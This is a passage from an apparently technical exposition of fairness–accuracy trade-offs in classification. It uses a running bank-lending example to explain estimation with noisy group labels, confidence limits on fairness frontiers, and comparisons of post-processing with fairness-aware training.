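Whether this helps depends on the predictions. Suppose a model identifies 95% of each group correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the bank's decisions. The gap between predicted groups would be 26.8 points, which is 3.2 points less than the true gap. The bank can estimate the 3.2-point shortfall from the 100 labelled people with a standard error of 4.6 points, and the 26.8-point gap from the other 900 with a standard error of 3.2. The combined estimate has a standard error of 5.7 points, as good as recording the group of about 290 people.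 If the bank instead uses postcode as its prediction, which is right for 75% of people, the estimate of the shortfall alone has a standard error of 10.1 points, and the bank would do better to use only the 100 labels.

Adding the intervals is also conservative. If each holds with probability $1-\alpha$, their sum holds with probability at least $1-2\alpha$. With the 95% accurate model, this method estimates the bank's gap to within 17.7 points at 95% confidence, hardly better than the 18.9 points from the labels alone. If the two samples contain different people, the two errors are independent, and using this fact gives 11.1 points.

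Taufiq and colleagues tested the method on Adult, COMPAS and a collection of celebrity photographs, with 50 labelled people and 2,000 to 2,500 unlabelled ones. When they replaced the missing groups with predictions without correction, the intervals missed many of the trade-offs measured with the true groups if the predictions were less than 90% accurate, but contained most of them at 90% accuracy. The corrected intervals contained them in both cases but were wider. Fifty labelled people are very few. A random 50 from Adult would include about 16 women, and only the two or so with high incomes would count for equal opportunity.

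### Setting thresholds with noisy labels

Sometimes the bank has a group label for everyone, but some labels are wrong, perhaps because a supplier guessed them or a clerk entered them carelessly. The bank might tune its rule on these labels and then apply it to new applicants whose true group it knows, as employers often do. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied when this still reduces disparity, using the version of Hardt and colleagues' method that starts from yes-or-no decisions and changes some of them at random.

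They found two conditions that together guarantee that neither error-rate gap grows:

- Among people with the same true group and the same outcome, wrong labels are unrelated to the model's decisions.
- For each outcome, the shares of mislabelled people in the two groups add up to at most 1, and neither share is itself 1.

If the shares add up to less than 1, any existing gap shrinks. The second condition is lenient, since labels that are wrong 40% of the time in both groups satisfy it. Their counterexamples show that the guarantee can fail if either condition is not met.

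Random mistakes in the group labels mix the two groups, so the recorded groups look more alike than the real ones. The method therefore measures a smaller gap and corrects less. The same happens for demographic parity in the bank example if each label is wrong with the same probability, regardless of the score, and the bank tunes its thresholds until the recorded groups have equal acceptance rates.

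| Wrong labels | Gap the bank measures before tuning | True gap after tuning to "zero" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 points | 0 | 67.0% |
| 10% | 23.6 points | 7.6 points | 67.9% |
| 20% | 17.5 points | 15.2 points | 68.8% |
| 50% | 0 | 30.0 points | 70.0% |

The tuned rules in the table all lie on the bank's true trade-off curve, so the noise has only moved the bank to a different point than it intended. If the bank also tests on noisy labels, it will report a gap of zero at 67.9% accuracy or better, and the curve will look more favourable than it is.

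Awasthi and colleagues also found, in most of their simulations, that more noise in the group labels left a larger gap and a smaller loss of accuracy. They proved that the error is no higher than with true group labels in a special case where all four combinations of group and outcome are equally common. In general it can be higher, though usually only slightly.

Their experiment on real data used records of 1,885 people to predict whether each person had used a given drug in the past decade. A separate model predicted each person's gender from two personality scores and was wrong 40% of the time. The table gives averages over 200 runs for three of the drugs.

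| Drug | Gap in true positive rates, before and after | Gap in false positive rates, before and after | Error before | Error, noisy labels | Error, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamines | 8.5 to 7.6 points | 10.6 to 6.5 points | 31.7% | 33.9% | 35.2% |
| Benzodiazepines | 7.4 to 6.4 points | 13.2 to 10.0 points | 35.1% | 36.9% | 39.0% |
| Cannabis | 9.2 to 9.1 points | 5.2 to 7.3 points | 21.4% | 22.7% | 25.5% |

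With labels this poor, the gaps shrink only a little, and one of the gaps for cannabis grows. Awasthi and colleagues attribute this increase to the small samples, since tuning with the true labels also raised that gap.

The first condition is the main concern. It is plausible when the group label is inferred from surname and the score is based on income, but doubtful when the label is inferred from postcode and the model also uses postcode. Awasthi and colleagues deliberately violated it on the Adult dataset by corrupting group labels only for people the classifier got wrong, and the gap rose sharply even at moderate noise.

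For example, suppose the bank wrongly records 150 of the 360 accepted members of group A as group B, but makes no other mistakes. It then measures an acceptance rate of 46.7% for group A and 49.1% for group B. To close this apparent gap with the smallest loss of accuracy, it lends to about 11 more people in group A who score 0.4, which widens the true gap from 30 points to 31.8.

### The curve a bank would draw

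Errors in measuring the gap also change which rule the bank stops at when it traces the curve. If the bank uses postcode shares as weights to measure the gaps of blind rules based on score and postcode, the current rule's gap appears to be 7.3 points instead of 30. The bank then starts to refuse people in postcode 2 who score 0.6, as the optimal blind rule does. After 80 refusals, both postcodes have an acceptance rate of 40%, so the weighted gap is zero and the bank stops. Accuracy is then 68.4%, so parity seems to have lowered it by 1.6 points.

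The true gap at that point is 20.4 points, and real parity under a blind rule would lower accuracy by 6.2 points. If the bank used the rule that achieves parity, the weighted estimate would show group B 13.7 points ahead. The plotted curve is too far to the left and ends long before the true curve. Weighting with probabilities that depend on the score as well as the postcode would fix this, because low scores are more common in group B. To estimate these probabilities, the bank needs data on people whose group and score are both known.

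Bounds avoid a false estimate of zero disparity but give little information about the trade-off. Each point on the curve becomes a horizontal bar, 104 percentage points long for both the current rule and the parity rule. The bank cannot even tell whether moving from the current rule to the parity rule would narrow or widen the gap. The move refuses about 178 people in postcode 2 and accepts about 44 in postcode 1, and the postcode shares allow the signed gap to change by anything from −40.5 to +19.4 percentage points.

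A hundred labelled applicants are enough to settle this. The true change is a fall of 30 points, and they would estimate it with a standard error of 8.4 points. They are less useful near the fair end of the curve, where a rule with no gap would, on average, appear to have a gap of about 8 points.

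## Estimating the best curve any model could reach

So far the bank has traced curves only for its existing model. If parity lowers that model's accuracy by three points, the bank or its regulator may want to know whether a different model would lose less. The answer depends on the best curve that a whole class of models, or any rule based on the recorded features, could reach. Nobody can trace either curve directly, because both depend on models that nobody has trained.

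### Why a lower bound is harder than an upper bound

Let $\tau(\psi)$ be the smallest disparity that any permitted rule attains with an accuracy of at least $\psi$. Any permitted rule, however poor, gives an upper bound on $\tau$ at its own accuracy. For example, if a rule is 68.8% accurate and has a disparity of 15 points, then $\tau(0.688)$ is at most 15 points.

Measuring the rule on a sample adds error, and Taufiq and colleagues allow for it by lowering the accuracy and raising the gap. Let $L_{\mathrm{acc}}$ be a lower limit for the rule's accuracy and $U_{\mathrm{gap}}$ an upper limit for its gap, each correct with probability at least $1-\alpha/2$. Then

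$$P\left(\tau(L_{\mathrm{acc}}) \le U_{\mathrm{gap}}\right) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Suppose the bank measures an accuracy of 68.8% and a gap of 15 points on 1,000 test applicants. Based on the limits, the bank can be 95% confident that some rule has an accuracy of at least 65.9% and a gap of at most 21.3 points.

A precise measurement of one rule's gap does not give a lower bound, because another rule may be equally accurate and have a smaller gap. The bank would also need to know the rule's shortfall, $\Delta(h) = \mathrm{gap}(h) - \tau(\mathrm{acc}(h))$. With the limits reversed, the guarantee is

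$$P\left(\tau(U_{\mathrm{acc}}) \ge L_{\mathrm{gap}} - \Delta(h)\right) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

For example, suppose, as in an earlier example, that the bank's application forms contain a detail that the model ignores and that separates likely from unlikely repayers among the people in group B who score 0.4. A rule that uses the detail can be 70.3% accurate with a gap of 17.5 points. The bank could test its current rule on 100,000 applicants and find that its accuracy is between 69.7% and 70.3% and its gap between 29.4 and 30.6 points. If it assumed a shortfall of zero, it would wrongly conclude that no rule with 70.3% accuracy has a gap below 29.4 points. The current rule's shortfall is 15 points, and the bank could not discover this by testing that rule on more applicants.

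### One network for every trade-off

Taufiq and colleagues estimate the curve of a model class, such as neural networks of a given design. The usual method trains a separate network for each of many values of $\lambda$ to minimise

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \times \text{smoothed gap}.$$

Cross-entropy is the standard training loss for classifiers. The smoothed gap compares the groups' average scores because standard training methods cannot directly minimise a gap in yes-or-no decisions. This $\lambda$ weights a training loss, so it is not the slope of the accuracy curve.

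They train one network instead, using an existing technique called You Only Train Once (YOTO). The network takes $\lambda$ as an extra input, and each training batch uses a new random $\lambda$ between 0.000001 and 10. Small side networks turn $\lambda$ into a factor and a constant, which rescale and shift values inside the main network. After training, an analyst can change $\lambda$ to get a different classifier, and measure each classifier on held-out data to obtain the two limits. The limits hold for a $\lambda$ fixed in advance, so an analyst who picks the best-looking $\lambda$ from the held-out results needs wider limits.

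The upper limit remains valid if the network is poorly trained, though it may be loose. For the lower limit, Taufiq and colleagues estimate the shortfall with a sensitivity check:

1. They train a few ordinary networks, each with one random $\lambda$.
2. On the held-out data, they find the largest amount by which any of these networks has a smaller gap than the YOTO network at the same or higher accuracy.
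3. They use this amount as $\Delta$ along the whole curve. If no extra network does better, $\Delta$ is zero.

The extra networks use the same features and the same smoothed gap as the YOTO network, so the check can show that the YOTO network did worse than separate training, but not that both fell short of the best possible curve. If the bank's extra models also ignored the detail on the form, the bank would still set $\Delta$ to zero.

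A theorem shows that the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-\gamma}$, for some $\gamma$ up to 1/2, as the number $n$ of training examples grows, provided the true curve has no jumps and the model class is not too complex. The theorem also assumes that training finds the model with the smallest measured gap at a given accuracy. The YOTO network minimises a smoothed version of that problem, so the theorem does not cover it directly.

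### How the intervals performed

Taufiq and colleagues tested the method on four datasets.

| Data | Examples | Prediction | Groups | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 people | Income above $50,000 | Gender | Logistic regression |
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants | Reoffending | African American or not | Logistic regression |
| CelebA | 202,599 photographs | Smiling | Gender | Image network |
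| Jigsaw | 107,106 online comments | Toxic language | Gender the comment mentions | BERT, a language model |

For each dataset they drew curves for the demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps, with the equalized odds gap defined as the average of the two differences in error rates. They computed 95% intervals from a tenth of the data using Hoeffding's inequality, Bernstein's inequality (which is tighter when the variance is small), the bootstrap and the normal approximation. All but Hoeffding's intervals were informative with as few as 500 held-out people on COMPAS and 1,000 examples on the other datasets. The curves differed widely between datasets. A gap near zero was much easier to reach on Jigsaw than on COMPAS, and on CelebA the demographic parity gap rose sharply once accuracy passed 90%. Training took about 105 minutes on average. Most of the alternative methods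 needed 40 models, each of which took 85 to 100 minutes to train.

Nobody knows the true curve for real data, so Taufiq and colleagues checked the lower limit by counting how many models from other fairness methods fell below it. They also used the upper limit to flag methods that were probably not on the curve. Averaged over all datasets and measures, no method had more than 3% of its models below the lower limit, although the share reached 15% for individual curves. The sensitivity check, which used two extra networks, moved the lower limit on two of the 12 curves, both on Adult. For equalized odds on Adult, 54% of the separately trained networks were below the limit without the check and none were below it with the check.

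One result does not fit this account. For equalized odds on COMPAS, their table lists 80% of the separately trained networks as below the lower limit, whether zero, two or five extra networks were used, although the text describes the YOTO network as better than most of the others. The 80% may have been swapped with the 17% listed as inside the interval. Even if only 17% were below the limit, the check would have missed a shortfall.

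The design used for Adult and COMPAS may explain some of the shortfall. In that design, $\lambda$ only rescales and shifts the log-odds from a logistic regression, by the same amounts for everyone. Changing $\lambda$ therefore moves a common cut-off without changing how the model ranks people, which is an inefficient way to close a gap. In the bank example, reducing the gap to zero by adjusting the score alone gives 57.2% accuracy, compared with 63.8% when the rule also uses the postcode.

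The same design makes their test on simulated data easier than it looks. They generated one feature, averaging 0 in one group and 1 in the other, and an outcome that depended on whether the feature was above 0.5, with 10% of outcomes reversed. They used 500,000 simulated people to calculate the true curve from all rules that accept people above some cut-off. All four kinds of interval contained this curve. But a logistic regression with a movable cut-off can represent exactly these cut-off rules, so the test does not cover cases where the best model changes its ranking as the fairness limit tightens.

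The estimated curve applies only to the chosen class and features, so a rule outside the class can go below the lower limit without contradicting it.

### Estimating the limit from outcome probabilities

Sharma and colleagues estimate the population curve for rules that may use group membership. The best such rule needs only the person's group and Bayes-optimal score, not their other features. Researchers call this score a soft label when it comes with the data, and they call the recorded outcome a hard label. Let $c_i$ be person $i$'s soft label and $g_i$ their group. Without a fairness limit, the lowest possible error rate is the average of $\min(c_i, 1-c_i)$, which at the bank is 30%.

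With a fairness limit, the thresholds depend on quantities that also have to be estimated. Sharma and colleagues therefore split the sample at random into two parts, of sizes $N_1$ and $N_2$:

1. On the first part, they estimate each group's share of the population and, by averaging soft labels, the share of people who have the outcome. For a given $\lambda$ they put these into the threshold formulas, and they replace any threshold outside the range from 0 to 1 with the nearer end.
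2. On the second part, they apply the thresholds and estimate the error rate and the gap.
3. They repeat this for other values of $\lambda$.

With $\hat\pi$ for the estimated share of people who have the outcome, the earlier accuracy formula, rewritten as an error rate, becomes

$$\hat R = \hat\pi + \frac{1}{N_2}\sum_{i \in \text{part 2}} (1-2c_i)\,\mathbf 1\{c_i \ge \hat t_{g_i}\}.$$

Calculating acceptance rates only requires counting the people accepted. The estimated true positive rate is the sum of $c_i$, the probability that person $i$ would repay, over the accepted people, divided by the expected number of people who would repay.

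Exact soft labels remove the randomness in whether each individual repays. Here are the standard errors for the bank's current rule, with 1,000 applicants and no split.

| | Recorded outcomes | Exact soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.4 points | 0.3 points |
| Demographic parity gap | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Equal opportunity gap | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |

The formula above loses this advantage for accuracy because it uses $\hat\pi$ from the first part and the sum from the second. With 500 people in each part, the standard error is again 1.4 points. Taking $\hat\pi$ from the second part as well would reduce it to 0.4 points, because the errors in the two terms would largely cancel.

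The theory assumes that the soft labels are exact and spread continuously within each group, without too many people close to any one value. The bank's four scores violate the second assumption. Under these conditions, Sharma and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values and bound their bias. For demographic parity, the bound on the bias of group $g$'s threshold is approximately

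$$\frac{\lambda}{\pi_g}\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi_g}{\pi_g N_1}}.$$

For group B at $\lambda = 0.12$, with 500 people in the first part, the bound is 0.016. The actual bias is about 0.0005, and the threshold's typical error in one sample is about 0.008, so the bound holds but is loose. It grows with $\lambda$, which makes the fair end of the curve the hardest to estimate. The bounds for the error rate and the gap also grow with the density of soft labels, because a small error in a threshold changes many decisions if many people are close to it.

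These guarantees hold for one fixed $\lambda$. Sharma and colleagues note that an analyst can cover a list of values chosen in advance by dividing the permitted failure probability among them. Their algorithm instead uses bisection, where each $\lambda$ depends on the last estimated gap, and they leave a guarantee for that to later work. For demographic parity, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides the missing guarantee for the gap, because it covers every pair of thresholds at once. The algorithm's pseudocode also contains an error, since it lowers $\lambda$ when the gap is still too large.

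### When the probabilities come from a model

Few datasets include soft labels. Sharma and colleagues used three sources. The first was simulated data with 100 features drawn from normal distributions, for which they could calculate the exact probabilities. The second was CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs each labelled by about 50 people, where the soft label is the share of annotators who chose each category. No standard fairness dataset has labels like these, so they invented a task by splitting the ten kinds of object into two outcomes, then splitting them differently into two groups. The third was Adult, with probabilities estimated by logistic regression.

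Sharma and colleagues compared their curve with four other methods, averaging over five runs. Three train or adjust classifiers, and all three had higher error than their curve at the same gap. The fourth, MIFPO, also computes a curve from calibrated scores, and for demographic parity it was lower than theirs in almost every case. They explain that MIFPO optimises a different lower bound, which varies more between samples and can be lower than the error any classifier could achieve.

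On Adult, the comparison is weak evidence that the estimate is correct, because a limit that is too optimistic would also be below every trained classifier. The source of the soft labels can distort the estimate in several ways.

- **Overconfident probabilities.** Suppose the bank's model reports 0.1 instead of 0.2, and 0.9 instead of 0.8. The most accurate decisions stay the same, but the estimated accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, which no rule based on these scores can reach.
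- **Calibrated but coarse probabilities.** If the model ignores the useful detail on the form, the method estimates a maximum accuracy of 70.0%, when 71.2% is possible. It has then estimated the curve of a fixed predictor, and a better model can beat it.
- **Averages over few annotators.** If the true probability is 0.5, the average of 50 annotators' answers will usually be slightly above or below it. The expected value of $\min(c,1-c)$ is then 0.44 instead of 0.5, so the limit is too optimistic.

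The bank can detect overconfidence by comparing the model's probabilities with recorded outcomes. This comparison can't detect coarse scores, because they can be perfectly calibrated. A soft-label curve from one model is therefore a valid limit for other models only if that model uses the available information almost perfectly. Sharma and colleagues leave the theory of noisy soft labels to future work.

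### Testing claims about the group-error frontier

Liu and Molinari estimate the group-error frontier through the support function of the convex set $\mathcal E$ of achievable error pairs. For a direction $q = (q_r, q_b)$, the support function is the largest value of $q_r e_r + q_b e_b$ over pairs $(e_r, e_b)$ in $\mathcal E$. When both weights are negative, this value is minus the smallest weighted error. At the bank, the direction $(-0.6, -0.4)$ gives −0.30, so the lowest overall error is 30%.

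The best rule in each direction can be found person by person. Let $\theta_d^g(x)$ be the expected loss from decision $d$ for people with features $x$, counting only members of group $g$ and dividing by that group's population share. Then

$$h(q) = E\left[\max_{d\in\{0,1\}}\ \left(q_r\,\theta_d^r(X) + q_b\,\theta_d^b(X)\right)\right].$$

Liu and Molinari estimate the four functions $\theta_d^g$ from the data, choose the better decision for each person, and average the results. They prove that the errors in the estimated support function are approximately normal in large samples, jointly across all directions. This lets them test claims about the frontier without estimating every rule on it.

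One can test whether excluding group membership makes the whole frontier worse. Liang and colleagues' theory implies that, under a mild condition, it does exactly when each group has a strictly lower error than the other at its own best point. The test multiplies the difference between the two groups' errors at one group's best point by the same difference at the other's. A clearly negative product is evidence that the whole frontier is worse. At the bank, the same rule is best for both groups, with errors of 32% and 27%, so the product is positive and there is no evidence that excluding group membership makes every point worse. It still makes some points worse, including the one where the two errors are equal.

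A second test checks whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, meaning a rule with no higher error for either group and a smaller difference between them. If the bank used a cut-off of 0.8 for everyone, the errors would be 39% in group A and 31% in group B. The current rule has a lower error for each group and a smaller difference, so it is a less discriminatory alternative to that cut-off. In general, a rule is on the frontier exactly when a straight line separates the achievable set from the set of pairs at least as good as the rule's own. The test measures how close any line comes to separating them, and rejects the hypothesis that the rule is on the frontier if none comes close enough. A rejection is evidence that an alternative exists, but a failure to reject may only mean that the sample is small.

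They also estimate the distance from a given rule to the fairest point. When decisions use only the score, the fairest point at the bank has errors of 33.9% in both groups, about 7 points from the current rule.

This approach estimates the best decision for everyone directly, so it doesn't need an estimate of a shortfall, as the lower limit for a trained network does. It relies instead on assumptions about how accurately the functions $\theta_d^g$ can be estimated from the data. The first draft, from February 2024, estimates these functions with polynomials and requires the functions to have at least 1.5 times as many derivatives as there are features, so 20 features require 30 derivatives. Features must be continuous, or the analyst must add a little noise to the discrete ones. The 2025 version uses a debiased machine-learning estimator, which corrects for the main effect of errors in the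 first-stage predictions. In that version, Liu and Molinari re-evaluated algorithms used in hospital care management and found alternatives on the frontier that were both fairer and more accurate. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend the theory to data that record outcomes only for selected people.

These results all concern differences in error, and their approximations improve as the sample grows. They do not limit the gap in acceptance rates, which at the bank is 30 points even though the errors differ by only 5 points.

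### What estimation costs each group

The population frontier describes what a designer could achieve with unlimited data. Fallah and colleagues study how close a designer can get to it with data from $n_A$ people in one group and $n_B$ in the other, when a single linear model must serve both. They measure each group's error as the average squared difference between predictions and outcomes.

The case of a single feature shows the main effects. Suppose the bank predicts how much a borrower will repay as a slope $\beta$ times one feature. The best slopes for the two groups are $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$, the average squared value of the feature in group $g$ is $m_g$, and the variance of the unpredictable part is $\sigma_g^2$. Group $g$'s error is then $\sigma_g^2 + m_g(\beta-\beta_g)^2$. If the bank puts weight $w$ on group A's error and $1-w$ on group B's, its best slope is

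$$\beta_w = \frac{w\,m_A\,\beta_A + (1-w)\,m_B\,\beta_B}{w\,m_A + (1-w)\,m_B}.$$

Let $m_A = m_B = 1$, $\beta_A = 2$, $\beta_B = 1$ and $w = 0.5$, so the best slope is $\beta_w = 1.5$. If sampling error leads the bank to use a slope of 1.6 instead, group A's error falls by 0.09 and group B's rises by 0.11, but the weighted error rises by only 0.01. Near the best slope, the effects on the two groups almost cancel in the weighted error. Fallah and colleagues show that estimation can also harm one group more on average over many samples, because the groups' features vary by different amounts and because of bias in the estimated model.

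The best way to estimate the model depends on what the lender knows about the features. A lender that has every applicant's features but repayment records for only a few borrowers effectively knows $m_A$ and $m_B$. It should estimate each group's slope separately by least squares and combine the slopes with the formula above. Fallah and colleagues prove that this method is minimax optimal, meaning that it has the smallest expected loss in the worst case they allow. If the lender has features only for the borrowers with repayment records, they recommend minimising the weighted error on that sample directly. No other method can reduce the worst-case expected loss by more than a constant factor.

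Uncertainty about the features is a second source of error. Even if the bank knew both slopes exactly, wrong values of $m_A$ and $m_B$ would make it combine the slopes in the wrong proportions. In the example, with 100 people per group, $\sigma_g^2 = 1$ and a normally distributed feature, uncertainty about the slopes adds about 0.005 to the weighted error, and uncertainty about the features adds 0.0025. If the slopes differed by 3 instead of 1, uncertainty about the features would add 0.0225.

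### Dividing a sampling budget

Suppose that each repayment record costs the same and the bank can afford a fixed number. If it already knows the features' distribution, the leading term of Fallah and colleagues' bound gives a version of Neyman allocation, a classical rule from survey sampling. With one feature, the rule is

$$\frac{n_A}{n_B} = \frac{w\,\sigma_A\sqrt{m_A}}{(1-w)\,\sigma_B\sqrt{m_B}}.$$

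The bank should collect more data on the group that has more weight, less predictable outcomes or more variable features. The group's share of the population matters only if the bank bases the weights on it. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to group A, the bank weights the two groups equally, and the groups are otherwise alike. If the bank samples 1,000 records in proportion to population, it gets 900 from group A and 100 from the other group, and the loss from estimation is 2.8 times as large as with 500 from each.

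If the bank has to learn about the features from the same records, the best split also depends on how much the groups differ. Errors in $m_A$ and $m_B$ distort the combination equally, whatever the weights, so equal samples reduce this distortion most. The next table shows the best split in the one-feature example when the bank puts 90% of the weight on group A.

| Difference between the groups' slopes | Share of records from group A |
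|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 85% |
| 10 | 55% |

A bank that expects the groups to differ greatly should therefore sample them almost equally, even if it cares far more about one of them. A small pilot sample would give a rough estimate of the difference.

The bounds along the whole frontier limit how far each group's error can be from its intended value, for every weight at once. This distance shrinks with the square root of the group sample sizes, so halving it takes about four times as many people. The results assume that the true relationship in each group is linear, and the sharper bounds also require features without extreme values or near-constant combinations. Varying the weight $w$ traces the whole frontier only in the balanced case, which is guaranteed when the unpredictable part of the outcome has the same variance in both groups. The same two sources of error appear in an extension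 to logistic regression, where the loss is cross-entropy rather than the share of wrong decisions.

Fallah and colleagues bound the distance between an estimated linear model and the best linear model. A nonlinear model, or one with more features, may do better than both.

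## Comparing post-processing with other fairness methods

In tests on US survey data, Cruz and Hardt found no evidence that in-processing gives a better trade-off than post-processing. They also identified two errors in earlier comparisons that had made post-processing look worse than it was. Many researchers expect in-processing to do better, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes a better trade-off as typical of in-processing.

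### Unequal gaps and unequal models

The first error is to compare methods at different levels of disparity. Most in-processing methods reduce the gap without eliminating it, while researchers have usually post-processed to a gap of exactly zero because popular software offered only that option. Suppose a researcher trains a model with a parity constraint and gets 68.8% accuracy with a gap of 15 points. Post-processing the bank's model to the same gap also gives 68.8%. If the researcher instead compares the trained model with the bank's post-processed rule for exact parity, which is 67.0% accurate, training wrongly appears to gain 1.8 points. The relaxed linear program avoids this error for equalized odds because it finds the best post-processed rule at any permitted gap.

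The second error is to compare methods that start from different base models. If the fairness-trained model uses a better algorithm, more features or more computing time, it may be more accurate for reasons unrelated to fairness. For example, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares a new training penalty with post-processing on the Adult census data. The penalised model was 83.3% accurate and the post-processed one 80.3%, with error-rate gaps of 2.3 and 2.1 points. The gaps are about equal, so the comparison avoids the first error. But the penalised model had an AUC of 90.2% and the post-processed one 84.4%, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. Setting thresholds doesn't change a model's scores, so either the post-processed model started from weaker scores or the researchers calculated its AUC after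 the method had altered its predictions. It would have been better to post-process the penalised model's own scores.

Comparing an attribute-aware rule with a blind one is similarly unfair, because post-processing does better when it is allowed to use group membership.

### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt deal with unequal base models by recovering an unconstrained model from a constrained one. Let $\pi_r(f)$ be model $f$ with the most accurate group-specific thresholds that keep the equalized odds gap no larger than $r$. Unprocessing is $\pi_\infty(f)$, which puts no limit on the gap. It keeps the scores from fairness training and sets the thresholds for accuracy alone.

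Suppose a supplier offers the bank a model trained to satisfy demographic parity. The model uses a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone, accepts 45% of each group and is 70.6% accurate, 3.6 percentage points better than the bank's own model post-processed to parity. The supplier attributes the higher accuracy to its fairness training.

But the supplier's model also has better information. The bank's model gives 210 people in group A a score of 0.6, while the supplier's model separates them into 120 who repay with probability 0.75 and 90 who repay with probability 0.4. Separately, the fairness training raised the scores of 60 people in group B to 0.55, so that they pass the cut-off, although their true probability of repaying is 0.4. To unprocess the model, the bank raises group B's cut-off to 0.6, and those 60 people no longer get loans.

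| Rule | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's model, no fairness limit | 30 points | 70.0% |
| Bank's model, post-processed to parity | 0 | 67.0% |
| Supplier's model, as delivered | 0 | 70.6% |
| Supplier's model, unprocessed | 15 points | 71.8% |
| Supplier's model, unprocessed and then post-processed to parity | 0 | 70.6% |

Post-processing the supplier's scores gives the same accuracy as the supplier's fairness training, so the whole 3.6-point advantage came from the better information. The supplier could have trained an ordinary model on the same data and set the thresholds afterwards.

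Unprocessing only changes the thresholds, so it cannot recover differences between people that fairness training has removed from the scores. If the training had given those 60 people the same score as the 80 people in group B who repay with probability 0.6, no threshold could separate the two sets, and the unprocessed accuracy would stay at 70.6%. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments on income data, this loss of information was small, and after unprocessing the fairness-trained models had about the same accuracy and disparity as the ordinary ones.

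### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt combined four kinds of model (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods. Two of the methods alter the data. One learns a new representation of each person, and the other removes the correlation between the features and the sensitive attribute. The other three act during training. Exponentiated gradient and grid search turn the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training problems on reweighted data. FairGBM builds the constraint into gradient boosting, which adds many small decision trees one after another. Including models trained without a fairness method, this gave 20 combinations. Cruz and Hardt trained each one 50 times with randomly chosen settings, or 1,000 models per experiment.

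They ran 11 experiments on six datasets. Five datasets came from the American Community Survey, and each of these appeared once with four racial groups and once with two. The sixth was a survey of medical spending. In each experiment, they followed the same steps:

1. Train the 1,000 models.
2. Unprocess every model on the tuning sample, and pick the one with the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness.
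3. Post-process that single model to each permitted equalized odds gap.
4. On the test sample, compare the resulting curve with the original decisions of all 1,000 models, using bootstrap intervals.

In all 11 experiments, the accuracy on the single model's curve matched or exceeded that of every other model at every level of disparity, within its 95% interval. The table covers the five census tasks with four groups.

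| Task | People | Accuracy of the chosen model | How it was trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | 82.1% | Gradient boosting, no fairness method |
| Public health coverage | 1.1 million | 80.8% | Gradient boosting, no fairness method |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | 71.3% | Gradient boosting after removing correlations |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | 77.0% | Gradient boosting with grid search |
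| Employment | 2.3 million | 83.1% | Gradient boosting after removing correlations |

In three of the five tasks, the chosen model came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt chose the model for its accuracy alone, so they argue that the fairness method must have helped by producing more accurate scores. Some fairness methods also had the advantage of more computing time, and exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as plain gradient boosting. Still, a bank that trained only ordinary models might have fallen slightly below the published curve on those three tasks.

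The design otherwise favours the competing methods, because a few of the 1,000 models on the plot will look better than they are by chance, and the post-processed curve had to match those too. Post-processing also matched strong methods, since exponentiated gradient and FairGBM produced good trade-offs on their own. The methods that alter the data did worse, and the learned representation reached low disparity only with a large loss of accuracy.

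The number of groups affects how hard the problem is, and much of the literature tests only two. On the income task with four racial groups, the most accurate model had an equalized odds gap of 0.38. When Cruz and Hardt kept only the two largest groups, White and Black, the gap was 0.16. They ran the two-group version to give the constrained methods their best chance, since there are then only two constraints to satisfy. But with two groups, the most accurate model already had a gap below 0.1 on four of the five tasks, and below 0.01 on two of them. Those two tasks are almost useless for comparing fairness methods because there is almost no disparity to remove.

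The medical survey is the weakest part of the evidence. It covers 49,075 people, and the task is to predict who will use medical services at least ten times in a year. Its intervals were the widest in the study, so "matched" may mean only that they were too wide to show a difference between the methods. Cruz and Hardt add that scores learned from a smaller dataset may be further from the true probabilities, which is when post-processing should be weakest. All six datasets are tables of survey answers, so the study did not cover images or text. It also covered only equalized odds and thresholds that depend on the person's group.

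### A model that leaves nothing to post-process

In theory, post-processing can perform poorly on other kinds of data. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a population in which post-processing the most accurate classifier produces a rule no more accurate than a coin toss, although a rule that is both accurate and fair exists.

Their construction has an adjustable parameter, and one setting can be illustrated with a lending example. Half of all applicants repay. Of those who repay, 90% belong to group A, and of those who default, 90% belong to group B. In each group, 80% of those who repay have a steady job, compared with 20% of those who default.

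| Group | Steady job | Share of applicants | Probability of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 37% | 97% |
| A | No | 13% | 69% |
| B | Yes | 13% | 31% |
| B | No | 37% | 3% |

The most accurate decision is to accept everyone in group A and refuse everyone in group B, which is right 90% of the time. A training method that only maximizes accuracy will therefore learn to decide by group and ignore the job. If the lender keeps only these yes-or-no answers and then wants equalized odds, it can only accept the same random share of each group, because everyone in a group has the same answer. The true positive rate then equals the false positive rate, and accuracy is 50%. Lending to everyone with a steady job would also satisfy equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, and would be 80% accurate.

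The same failure occurs with the hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise. It can also occur when the model produces probabilities but the lender restricts it too much. If the model may use only one feature, group membership is the better choice, and the model scores everyone in group A 0.9 and everyone in group B 0.1. No threshold can separate people within a group, so accuracy under equalized odds is again 50%.

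Woodworth and colleagues concluded that training has to take fairness into account, but the procedure they recommend still ends with post-processing. It trains a model on half of the data under an approximate fairness constraint, then adjusts the model's decisions on the other half to reduce the remaining gap.

### Why the counterexample and the theorem agree

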